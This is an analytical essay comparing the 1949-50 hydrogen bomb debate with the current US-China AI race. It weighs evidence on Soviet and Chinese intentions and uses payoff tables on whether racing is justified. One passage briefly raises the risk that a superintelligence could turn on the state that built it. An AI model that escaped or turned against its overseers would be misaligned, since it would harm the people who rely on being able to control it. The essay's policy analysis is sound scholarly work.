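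Each government was partly right about the other's work on the hydrogen bomb. In January 1950 the Americans suspected that the Soviet Union could build one. The Soviet Union had been studying the bomb under government orders for a year and a half, and its best design was workable. But anyone in Washington who thought it had already decided to build one was wrong, because that decision came a few weeks later. In 1948 the Soviet leaders had likewise mistaken American research for something closer to a weapon. By March 1950 each government had the programme that the other had feared, and an official on either side could have cited the other's programme as proof that he had been right.

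## Whether American restraint on the hydrogen bomb would have been matched

In October 1949 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed a way to find out whether the Soviet Union would give up the hydrogen bomb if the United States did. The majority of the General Advisory Committee, on which they both served, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the weapon. Fermi and Rabi wanted Truman to declare that it was wrong to start such a programme and to invite all nations to join the United States in a pledge not to do so. Truman never made the offer, so nobody knows how Stalin would have answered. But there is evidence about what he was likely to do, and about how much the United States would have lost if he had refused or cheated.

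### A pledge that a test would expose

The pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed against developing the hydrogen bomb did not depend on trusting Stalin. In their annex to the report of the General Advisory Committee, they wrote that even without inspectors, the United States could very probably detect another country's preparations once they led to a test. American aircraft had detected the first Soviet atomic test two months before. The whole committee agreed that only a full-scale explosion, not calculations or small experiments, could show whether a hydrogen bomb worked, and that many explosions might be needed. A government could therefore start work in secret, but it could not prove that its bomb worked without a test that the United States would very probably detect.

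If a country broke the pledge not to develop a hydrogen bomb, Fermi and Rabi thought the American stock of atomic bombs was enough for "military" retaliation against the bomb's "production or use". They did not explain what retaliating against production would mean, but read literally, it is a threat of preventive war.

The six members of the majority wrote that the United States should never produce the bomb. They asked for nothing in return, and hoped to limit war "by example". Oppenheimer later tried to soften this position. According to the transcript in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he testified that the committee had told the Atomic Energy Commission its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. When his questioner read him the sentence about never producing the bomb, Oppenheimer conceded that it opposed the whole programme, not just a crash programme.

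The two positions are closer in writing than this suggests. Fermi and Rabi called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", which sounds like a reason not to build it whatever anyone else did. Only the main report, which Oppenheimer signed for the whole committee, describes their commitment not to build it as conditional on the Soviet response.

A conditional pledge of restraint can work on an ambitious rival as well as a frightened one, provided that each side can catch the other cheating in time. Suppose Stalin's first choice was to have the hydrogen bomb alone and his second was for neither side to have it. An unconditional American promise not to build it would have offered him his first choice. Under a conditional pledge, he couldn't have expected to get that, since his first test would have restarted the American programme, so he might have settled for his second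 choice.

### What Stalin would probably have done

Andrei Sakharov, who invented the Layer Cake design, thought the Soviet Union would not have matched American restraint. In his memoirs, published in English in 1990, he wrote that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Beria from developing the hydrogen bomb, because they already understood what it could do. He thought that if the Americans had abandoned or suspended their work, the Soviet leaders would have seen it as a trick or as stupidity, and in either case would have continued their own work and exploited the mistake as soon as they could.

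Few people were better placed to judge than Sakharov, but in January 1950 he was a 28-year-old physicist who did not sit in on Stalin's decisions. He was also writing about an American halt, which is closer to what the majority wanted than to the bargain Fermi and Rabi proposed. His verdict is therefore strong evidence that Stalin would not have followed a good example, but weaker evidence that he would have rejected a bargain.

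David Holloway's conclusions about Stalin support the same view. In the interview on the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's website, he says he began his book on the Soviet bomb sharing Niels Bohr's hope that governments might treat the atomic bomb as a common threat and cooperate against it, but had lost that hope by the time he finished. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Truman had spoken frankly to him about the American one in 1945. Stalin's rule was never to look intimidated, and in 1946 he told a journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

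These remarks concern the atomic bomb, which the Americans already had. A mutual pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb would have left both sides without one, so Stalin's reasons for wanting the atomic bomb don't necessarily apply. But he had another reason to refuse. Holloway says the Soviet stockpile was about a tenth the size of the American one for most of the 1950s. A ban on the hydrogen bomb would have preserved the American advantage, which even a Soviet leader with no aggressive aims might have disliked.

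Soviet interest in fusion also predated Truman's announcement and did not depend on it. Goncharov reports that in a September 1945 memo the physicist Yakov Frenkel suggested using atomic bombs to fuse light nuclei. Holloway finds no sign that Soviet scientists had a moral debate like the General Advisory Committee's until the test of November 1955, after which Sakharov saw birds writhing on the ground with their eyes burnt out.

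Goncharov quotes no Soviet leader who gave Truman's announcement as the reason for building the bomb, but Holloway describes a letter in which Beria did. Beria asked for draft decrees as soon as the news from Washington arrived, and in late February he sent them to Stalin, who signed at once. In the covering letter, Beria wrote that the enemy seemed about to get a new and very powerful weapon. He wrote that a Soviet one would be difficult and expensive, but that the country needed it because the Americans would have theirs.

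Officials who want money often point to a rival, so the letter may not give Beria's only reason. But he had put off acting on his scientists' recommendation since the previous summer, at first because the atomic test took priority. The letter is good evidence that the American decision affected when the Soviet Union started and how hard it worked, but much weaker evidence that Stalin would never have started otherwise. Premise 1, that the rival will race whatever we do, was probably true of Stalin if "race" means building the bomb eventually, but it is more doubtful if "race" means building it as fast as he did.

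#### Whether Moscow could have caught Washington

Fermi and Rabi wrote about detecting a test "by another power", but the pledge would have bound the United States too, and in 1949 the Soviet Union was much worse at detecting tests. Holloway cites a memo from after Stalin's death in March 1953, in which officials told the new prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, that the American test of November 1952 had probably been thermonuclear. They did not know how powerful it was. By 1954 Soviet aircraft were collecting debris over China and the Soviet Union, and Soviet scientists could confirm that the American tests that spring were thermonuclear.

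For the first few years of the pledge, Stalin would have had to rely on spies, newspaper leaks and American good faith. He might have found the leaks reassuring, since the American press was hard to silence. But the pledge would have looked much less verifiable from Moscow than from Washington, and he could have refused it for that reason alone.

### York's two alternative histories

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought the argument over Stalin's intentions could largely be avoided. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he assumed that the United States held back and the Soviet Union ignored its example, and asked what would have happened next.

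In both of Herbert York's alternative histories, the Americans follow the rest of the committee's advice. They make more and better fission bombs and continue work on "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient. By November 1952 or earlier, they have tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb, as they did in reality. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tests its Layer Cake bomb, which yields a few hundred kilotons. The Americans detect the test and recognise that fusion was involved, but the Soviet Union has only caught up with the largest American bomb. The United States then starts a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb.

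Had that programme merely repeated the pace of the real one, York calculated, it would have produced a multi-megaton explosion in April 1956. He expected it to go faster. It would have had wider political support, three more years of theoretical work, data from the boosting test of 1951, and electronic computers that had barely been running when the real bomb was designed. He therefore put the American test between September 1955 and April 1956. His two histories differ only in when the Soviet Union gets there:

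| | First American multi-megaton test | First Soviet multi-megaton test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| "Most probable" alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| "Worst plausible" alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst plausible alternative history, the United States ends up between two months ahead of the Soviet Union and five months behind it. York thought such a gap meant little, because building a large number of weapons usually takes several years after a successful test, and the United States could produce them faster. In the most probable history, the United States keeps a substantial lead, because the Soviet Union has no American test to learn from until 1955 or 1956.

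Lewis Strauss, the commissioner who had campaigned for the bomb, said that if the Americans had waited for the Soviet test, they might never have had time to catch up. His alarm makes sense only if the Soviet device of August 1953 was equal to the American one tested nine months earlier, and it wasn't. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, put the interval between corresponding designs at three years.

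#### How well York's argument has aged

York was wrong about one detail, the effect of the American test of 1952. He thought it had spurred the Soviet Union by revealing that a much bigger bomb was possible, and that its fallout might have held clues to the design. The memo to Malenkov shows that Soviet leaders didn't know how big the explosion was, and Holloway says Soviet scientists did not work out the design from debris. The American tests of 1954 seem to have spurred the Soviet Union instead. This strengthens York's argument, because under restraint the United States would not have carried out those tests either. His worst plausible history, in which Soviet scientists find the two-stage design on schedule with nothing to prompt them, is therefore quite pessimistic.

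His American timetable is more open to doubt. Teller and Ulam had their decisive idea while finishing calculations for a fusion experiment called George, which the government had added to its 1951 tests in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. Teller said that without a significant test nobody would have had the confidence to go on. Even with more money and faster computers, a programme started in 1953 might have taken an extra year to reach the same idea. With that delay, the United States would have finished up to 17 months behind the Soviet Union in the worst plausible case.

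York thought the stock of fission weapons would have protected the United States even if the Soviet Union had got the hydrogen bomb first. A later study by the Russian weapons laboratory, reported by Holloway, casts some doubt on this. The laboratory concluded that the roughly 1,000 fission bombs the United States had in 1953 could not have won a war against the Soviet Union, whereas its 1957 arsenal, which included hydrogen bombs, could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert. But a country can deter an attack without being able to win a war, and few governments would start one knowing that several hundred atomic bombs might fall on their cities.

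York also thought restraint might have led to arms control, a better result than safety alone. If the hydrogen bomb had come a few years later, Eisenhower and Khrushchev would have had to deal with it, and both were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin. York gave this much less than an even chance of working, but thought the benefit would have been worth a small risk. Khrushchev took the danger seriously, and recalled that he couldn't sleep after his first briefing on nuclear weapons in 1953. In March 1954 leading Soviet scientists warned the government that a war with such weapons could end all life on earth. But by then both countries had tested fusion devices, and leaders who had never seen a hydrogen bomb explode might have been less frightened of it.

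### The offer that nobody made

In a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, accepted York's technical case but rejected its political judgment. He argued that no president could have unilaterally forgone the hydrogen bomb and then politically survived the news of an apparent Soviet breakthrough. Bundy thought Truman had decided correctly, given the choice Truman's advisers put to him.

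Bundy was troubled that nobody had given Truman a better choice. He thought the United States could have proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests, under which neither country would set off a fusion explosion large enough for the other to detect in the atmosphere. Both could have continued theoretical research. The ban would not have required inspectors to enter the Soviet Union, which had rejected the elaborate American plan of 1946 for international control. Bundy thought one good discussion could have turned Fermi and Rabi's pledge into such a treaty. In 1963 the two countries agreed to a similar ban on atmospheric tests, which they lived with for decades.

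That discussion never took place. Bundy found no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate, and the two men did not lobby for their idea. Oppenheimer understood it, but he warned the diplomat George Kennan that any plan less strict than the 1946 plan would cause too much argument inside the government to be ready in time. Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked Oppenheimer and James Conant, another member of the committee, why American restraint should lead to Soviet restraint. According to Bundy, neither man ever gave a solid reason. They were defending the majority's position, and there may have been no solid reason to give for it. Fermi and Rabi had at least the beginning of an answer, but Bundy found no evidence that Acheson ever studied it.

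A test ban could prevent the hydrogen bomb only if it came before the first successful test. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military science during the war, saw this early in 1952 and took his case to Acheson. A State Department disarmament panel chaired by Oppenheimer also urged the government not to hold the test. By then the programme had too much momentum, and the test went ahead that November.

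Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have agreed to a ban, and later evidence makes Stalin's agreement less likely. But offering one could have been useful even if he had refused. A president who had proposed a ban and then caught the Soviet Union testing could have blamed Moscow and asked Congress for a crash programme. That would have removed much of the political danger Bundy saw in holding back alone.

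### Restraint that a country can afford

The claim that Stalin would have built the hydrogen bomb anyway supports only premise 1 of the racing argument, though it is often cited as proof that American restraint would have been foolish. York accepted that premise but disputed premise 5, that no less dangerous course would do as well. If he was right, the United States could have offered a pledge, continued its research, watched for a Soviet test and started work on the bomb in earnest when it saw one, with little loss of security. The same facts weaken premise 3, that our racing makes the rival's winning much less likely. The Soviet Union was unlikely to win a usable monopoly whether or not the United States hurried, so *p* − *q* in the earlier formula was small.

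York had the advantage of hindsight, whereas Truman did not know in January 1950 how far Soviet scientists had got. The first Soviet atomic bomb had shocked Washington, though York points out that it shouldn't have. At the end of the war, most American atomic scientists expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years, and it took four years and six weeks. But the main parts of York's argument were available at the time. The committee had told the government that a rival would have to test, that American instruments would probably detect it, and that the existing stockpile would be a sufficient answer. This gave Truman's advisers reason at least to find out whether waiting was safe.

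The United States could safely wait because it was ahead. The Soviet Union had far fewer bombs, and if it had waited for an American test, it might have recognised the test too late. The Soviet mirror argument was therefore stronger than the American original on premise 5, although most Americans would have thought a Soviet victory much worse than an American one.

### Where AI is different

If a country needs *t* months to build a weapon from scratch and starts only when it gets warning, *w* months before its rival finishes, it would finish *t* − *w* months after the rival. It can safely wait for that warning if the gap is no more than *g* months, the longest it could survive.

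In York's worst plausible history, the United States needed 25 to 32 months (*t*) to finish its own bomb once it began responding. The Layer Cake test gave it 27 months' warning (*w*), so it finished at most five months late. If the Soviet Union had skipped the Layer Cake and tested only its finished design, the United States would have had no warning and finished 25 to 32 months late. York thought building a large arsenal took several years after a first test, so the United States might have survived even that delay.

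An AI developer can train and test a dangerous system inside an ordinary data centre without causing an explosion or releasing anything that drifts across a border. Other kinds of inspection might detect the work, but a country that relied only on Fermi and Rabi's "available physical means" might get no warning. The lag behind a rival that a country could survive may also be shorter than it was with the hydrogen bomb. A bomb design is of little use until factories have made many bombs, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of a finished AI system at once on chips it already owns. If those copies speed up its research, its lead may grow before anyone else notices it.

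On the other hand, catching up may be quicker in AI. A country that pauses just short of a dangerous system still has its chips, researchers and unfinished models, and can learn or steal a good deal from a rival's success. If it needs six months to finish and gets two months' warning, it ends up four months behind. That delay would make the pause too risky if Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could be decisive, but not if a country needs a lead of several years to overcome a nuclear-armed rival.

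A country can shorten *t* by staying ready, but this makes its restraint harder to believe. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee recommended new facilities for producing neutrons, which could make both material for ordinary atomic weapons and tritium for hydrogen bombs. The majority asked the Atomic Energy Commission to understand that these were not a step towards the hydrogen bomb, but a Soviet spy who saw the plans would have had no evidence of this beyond the majority's assurance. A large reserve of idle AI chips would raise the same suspicion, and the rival would have good reason to keep one too.

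The comparison also leaves out the danger that a superintelligence could turn on the state that built it. Truman did not have to weigh a comparable danger, and a country that does could reasonably accept a larger risk of falling behind than York was willing to defend.

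## What the United States and China each say about the other's AI programme

Hardly any internal government papers on AI are public yet, unlike those on the hydrogen bomb, so the evidence of motive is mostly speeches, plans and press conferences. Officials who want money or lighter regulation have reason to mention a rival whatever they privately believe. Still, their statements show which arguments each side makes in public, and whether anyone in China argues that it must race because the United States is racing.

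### American statements

In 2024 a congressional commission, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for a Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and opened it by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). In the plan, the administration predicts that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and benefit economically and militarily. It also calls for fewer regulations and compares the contest to the space race, which the United States won.

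The law professors Arbel and Tokson also collect statements by individual officials. Vice President JD Vance worried that if the United States paused to work on safety, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." That is a version of premise 2, that the rival's winning would be much worse than ours. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth came closer to the whole racing argument when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI more widely. He told them to accept the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims don't quite match its users', because moving too slowly would be riskier. That comparison is premise 4, though he put no numbers on the risks.

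On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his call for slower progress, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Rendall and colleagues also quote his claim that the United States is leading China "and all others, and will continue to do so". According to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), he also dismissed the warnings of an existential threat as "a hoax". Someone who believes the threat is a hoax doesn't need to justify racing as the lesser evil. Critics would have to persuade him that the technology is dangerous before the symmetry objection could matter to him.

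American officials also disagree about what winning means. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Biden officials who wanted above all to keep China from reaching AGI first. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and his colleague David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". An official who shares Sacks's aim is competing for customers and may want to sell chips to China. The administration has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips there under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race.

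Other Americans mainly want to hold China back, which is different from racing. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

### Chinese statements

Chinese officials answered Amodei's September essay quickly. The Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026) quotes the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody's interest and that all parties should work together. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. In a separate dispute over Chinese firms copying American models, the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

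Reuters found the same view among Chinese researchers, who argue in Hall, Pan and Baptista's *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques* that slowing the most advanced models could preserve the American lead. This looks like the reaction Andrei Sakharov expected Stalin would have had to an American halt to the hydrogen bomb, which he thought Stalin would have regarded as a trick. But the Chinese critics can also point to Amodei's essay, which asks for both a global slowdown and continued restrictions on chip sales to keep the American lead. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article, said that Beijing's obvious question about safety cooperation with a country that is also restricting China's computing power is "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

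The containment reading contains parts of the mirror argument. If a slowdown would keep China in second place, that supports premise 5's claim that slowing down isn't an equally good alternative to speed. The complaint about monopoly suggests a self-interested version of premise 2. But none of these speakers defends premise 4 by admitting that faster Chinese development might cause a catastrophe and arguing that the risk is worth taking. One of them, the trade researcher Zhou Mi, even denies that the two countries think alike. In a Global Times article that the Russian state outlet Sputnik republished as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), he said Americans assume that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others". A state newspaper chooses whom to quote, so his remark shows what Beijing is willing to have published, which may not be what its planners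 believe.

The best-known Chinese call for speed came from Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment. The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* reports his remarks at a Shanghai conference in September 2026. Xu said that American developers have enormous computing power and may perceive risks that Chinese developers can't. He said the Chinese "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too. He added that China had to balance developing AI against managing its dangers.

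Xu called for speed because, he said, Chinese developers are too far behind to see the danger. He didn't mention any harm that an American victory would do, so this is less of a call to race than it sounds out of context. According to *AI危機丨華為*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, he also said that all entrepreneurs want China and the United States to coexist peacefully. His reasoning is still odd, because Chinese developers could learn a good deal about the danger without catching up, by reading American accounts of what went wrong. OpenAI had promised that same week to publish such accounts regularly. Xu could reply that a rival's reports are hard to trust and that some safety research needs a powerful model to work on. He also has a commercial interest in faster development, because he has computing equipment to sell.

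Chinese officials publicly treat advanced AI as a serious danger. In September 2026 the government released its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. A columnist in Mint reports that it describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether the technology could exceed human control. The government also published it in English, which the columnist thinks was for Western readers. President Xi Jinping has told Donald Trump that "AI must be kept under human control", and the head of the Ministry of State Security wants China to speed up work on a system for managing AI's security risks. These officials acknowledge the danger more readily than Trump does, but they cite it as a reason for control, not as a risk worth taking to beat the United States.

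In public, Chinese leaders use parts of the mirror argument but don't combine them. They might make the whole argument in private. A government that meant to race would have good reason not to say so, since that would push its rival to move faster.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, as concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The standfirst of his article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the companies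 racing to AGI are mostly American ones racing each other.

Ó hÉigeartaigh could be right about the origin of the story that China is racing even if the story is true. In January 1950 only Americans were talking publicly about a Soviet hydrogen bomb, although Soviet physicists had already been working on one for a year and a half.

Transformer points out that China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading the technology through industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would probably require. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer,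 raised about $2 billion from private investors and its stock market listing, whereas Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and conclude that it is "far from clear" that a race is under way.

The spending gap is the hardest part of this evidence to interpret. A country may spend little on superintelligence because it doesn't want it or because it lacks the means. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Xu says that Huawei can't make enough AI equipment to meet demand at home. If a shortage of chips is holding China back, we can't infer much from its present conduct about what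 it would do with more of them.

Other evidence suggests that China is more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite, as a contrasting source, an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan (roughly $140 billion) investment and a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. This travel instruction is a mild form of the secrecy that Rendall and colleagues find missing.

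Chinese organisations also put effort into getting American chips. According to The Straits Times, at least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese armed forces have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with helping to send restricted chips to Chinese customers, which he denies. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that almost matched its leading American rivals, a White House official accused it of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. The Chinese government disputes this.

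The evidence most awkward for Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument concerns vocabulary. The Mint columnist cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China has got further with self-improving AI than many people in the West realise, and that they miss this partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms. If so, the absence of "AGI" and "superintelligence" from national plans is weak evidence that nobody is working towards them. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Transformer treats the term as a sign of practical aims, but it could also cover very ambitious ones.

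All this shows that Chinese developers are competing hard, but not that they are racing. A company that only wanted to sell good software would also want the best chips, and a developer could stay just behind the leader by copying, without trying to finish first. Better evidence of racing would be a state project that pooled the country's chips, or a developer that dropped safety tests because an American model was about to be released.

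Neither side's evidence comes from disinterested observers working independently. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues cite both that paper and his earlier work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Many of the accusations about chips come from the American government, which wants to restrict the chips. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress, and recommends that any government building AGI make a serious intelligence effort to find out how far its rival has got. The evidence up to early October 2026 better supports calling a Chinese race to superintelligence "far from clear" than calling it "fiction".

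### If the two sides want different things

The United States and China may be competing for different things. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner. According to Rapley, the Trump administration thinks the first country to reach superintelligence will win, while Beijing is competing over a longer period and sees no reason to slow down because Americans are frightened of their own systems.

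If Rapley is right, the American argument for racing is weaker than it would be against a rival with the same aims. In the earlier example, racing cut China's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which justified up to ten points of extra extinction risk. A China that mostly wants AI in its factories might have only a 10 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence first if the United States held back. If racing cut that to 5 per cent, the limit on extra risk would fall to two and a half points. The American case would then be weaker because Chinese leaders are *not* acting on the mirror argument, whereas in the usual form of the symmetry objection it is weaker because they are.

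A Chinese official would have better evidence for premise 1 than an American has. If American companies are racing mainly against each other, they will probably keep racing whatever China does. That alone wouldn't justify a Chinese race, because a country well behind might add a lot of danger for only a small chance of changing who wins.

The two countries can alarm each other even if their aims differ, because the same chips can run a factory or train a superintelligence. Washington restricts China's access to them partly to prevent military and AGI breakthroughs there, but Beijing also sees the restriction as a brake on economic growth. The Standard attributes Huawei's outsize share of China's $50 billion AI chip market to the American controls, and Xu calls self-sufficiency in chips a road that China must take. An American official who sees China's chip industry growing and its military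 laboratories seeking Nvidia chips may conclude that China is racing to superintelligence. This would be a security dilemma even if only one country were aiming for superintelligence.

Rapid American development may also give China the means to race before it has decided to. Arbel and Tokson point to o1, OpenAI's first model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked, but competitors learned from its success that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last much longer. Stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have stayed hard to copy for decades, because making them takes huge factories and skills that engineers can't learn from a published paper.

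A country that keeps improving AI for its economy may eventually build something close to superintelligence, even without aiming to. The difference in aims gives the United States some time to slow down safely, but nobody knows how much.

### If each side comes to believe in the race

The two countries' positions could become fully symmetrical if leaders in both decided that the race was real, which is the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn about. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 about what would happen "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", which implies that Chinese leaders had not yet recognised its importance. Loud American preparations for a race are among the things most likely to change that.

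There are some signs that this is happening. The researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark at one meeting, but it suggests that American talk of a race might provoke China to race even without persuading Xi himself, by weakening the people who would advise him against it.

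Officials in Washington have used Chinese progress in a similar way. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required some safety reporting from developers. David Sacks then said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because the order had hamstrung American companies without regard for whether China would do the same. The timing makes it very unlikely that R1 prompted the revocation, so Sacks was using the model to defend a decision Trump had already made. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, later analysis suggested that simple extrapolation from known trends could have predicted R1's performance, so the model appears to have been ordinary progress.

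The exchange over Amodei's essay followed the same pattern. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. The Global Times article treated both his remark and Amodei's appeal as expressions of the same wish to keep China down. The article gives American readers a reason to think China would never agree to slow down.

But neither government has fully committed to this view of the other yet. The Chinese framework treats loss of control as a problem to watch for, and at their September summit the two presidents agreed to begin a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits.

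### The same argument among companies

Companies also justify their pace by pointing to their competitors'. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticises Amodei's January 2026 essay for affirming Anthropic's commitment to racing because others will go ahead regardless. This is premise 1, applied to rival companies as well as rival countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI used the argument in 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. He told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

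Premise 1 is easier to defend for a company than for a country. If one of five leading laboratories stops, four remain, and they may hire its researchers. Premise 5 is harder to defend for a company, because the US government could impose the same precautions on all American companies at once, while no comparable authority exists over the United States and China.

Companies that oppose such laws often point to China. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a 2024 California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules. The companies' argument is then that competitors keep any one company from slowing down, and that competition with China means the government mustn't slow them all down. If China isn't racing, the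 government is free to slow them all down.

In September 2026 Amodei promised to slow Anthropic's development of its most advanced models, and OpenAI and other American competitors pledged similar measures. If they keep those promises, they will have shown that, at least among themselves, the claim that others will go ahead regardless is false. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted in the article that Sputnik republished, expects them to break their promises. He said every company wants the others to slow down "while they keep running". If he is right about what they want, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each has a reason to break its pledge unless a law or some other penalty changes its incentives.

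## Differences between rivals that could justify only one of them

One government might use superintelligence far better than its rival, have many more chips, or know much more about what the other is doing. Such a difference is a symmetry breaker if it leaves at most one side with a sound case for racing. In this table of candidates, "we" means whichever side is speaking.

| Claim | Premise it supports | Could it be true of only one side? | Could both sides sincerely claim it? |
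|---|---|---|---|
| Our victory would be better for the world | 2 (the rival's winning would be much worse) | Yes, and never of both | Yes |
| They began the race | 1 (the rival will race whatever we do) | Yes, or of neither | Yes |
| They are ahead of us | 5 (no less dangerous course would do as well) | Yes, on any one measure | Yes, by using different measures |
| We take more care over safety | 4 (our racing adds less danger than it averts) and part of 2 | Yes | Yes |
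| We know more about them than they know about us | 1 | Yes | Yes, especially if the evidence is secret |

Both sides could sincerely make each of these claims, so whether a claim justifies one side's racing depends on whether it is true and, if it is, how strongly it supports that side's case.

### When one victory really would be better

Call the two sides A and B, and grant that A's victory would be far better for the world. It doesn't matter here which country A is. Let the figures from Case 1 stand for value to the whole world: 100 for A's victory, 60 for a balance, 20 for B's victory and 0 for a catastrophe, with a 2, 15 or 30 per cent risk of catastrophe if neither side, one or both race. The four possible outcomes have these values:

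| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A races | 42 | 85 |
| A holds back | 17 | 58.8 |

B shouldn't race, whatever A does, because B's racing lowers the world's outcome from 85 to 42 if A races and from 58.8 to 17 if A holds back. B's leaders can state the same five premises as A's, but premise 2 is false in B's case, so the mirror argument is unsound even though it has the same form as the original.

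It doesn't follow that A may race. That depends on what B will actually do, which may not be what B ought to do.

- If B will race regardless, A's racing is worth 42 and its restraint 17, so A should race.
- If B will do whatever A does, A's racing is worth 42 and its restraint 58.8, so A should hold back.
- If B will hold back regardless, A's racing is worth 85 and its restraint 58.8.

If B will never race, A does better by racing, but the racing argument doesn't justify it, because premise 1 is false and there is no rival's victory to prevent. A would be exposing everyone to a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe to turn a tolerable outcome into a better one, which is harder to defend than taking a risk to avert a disaster.

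A usually won't know which kind of rival it has. Suppose A is sure that B will hold back if A does, and thinks there is a probability *m* that B will race if A races. Racing is then worth 42*m* + 85(1 − *m*), which is less than the 58.8 from holding back once *m* is above about 61 per cent. If A is instead unsure whether B will copy it or race regardless, the threshold is about 60 per cent. In both cases, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than about 60 per cent likely to copy it, even though A is right about whose victory would be better.

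B's leaders probably don't agree that A is the better side. If they swap the values of the two victories and judge the risks as A does, they will want to race whatever A does, and premise 1 will be true for A. But they might instead do whatever A does if they thought the technology was more dangerous than A thinks, or if they expected A to start racing as soon as they did. In the second case, they would value holding back at 58.8 and racing at 42, so they would hold back.

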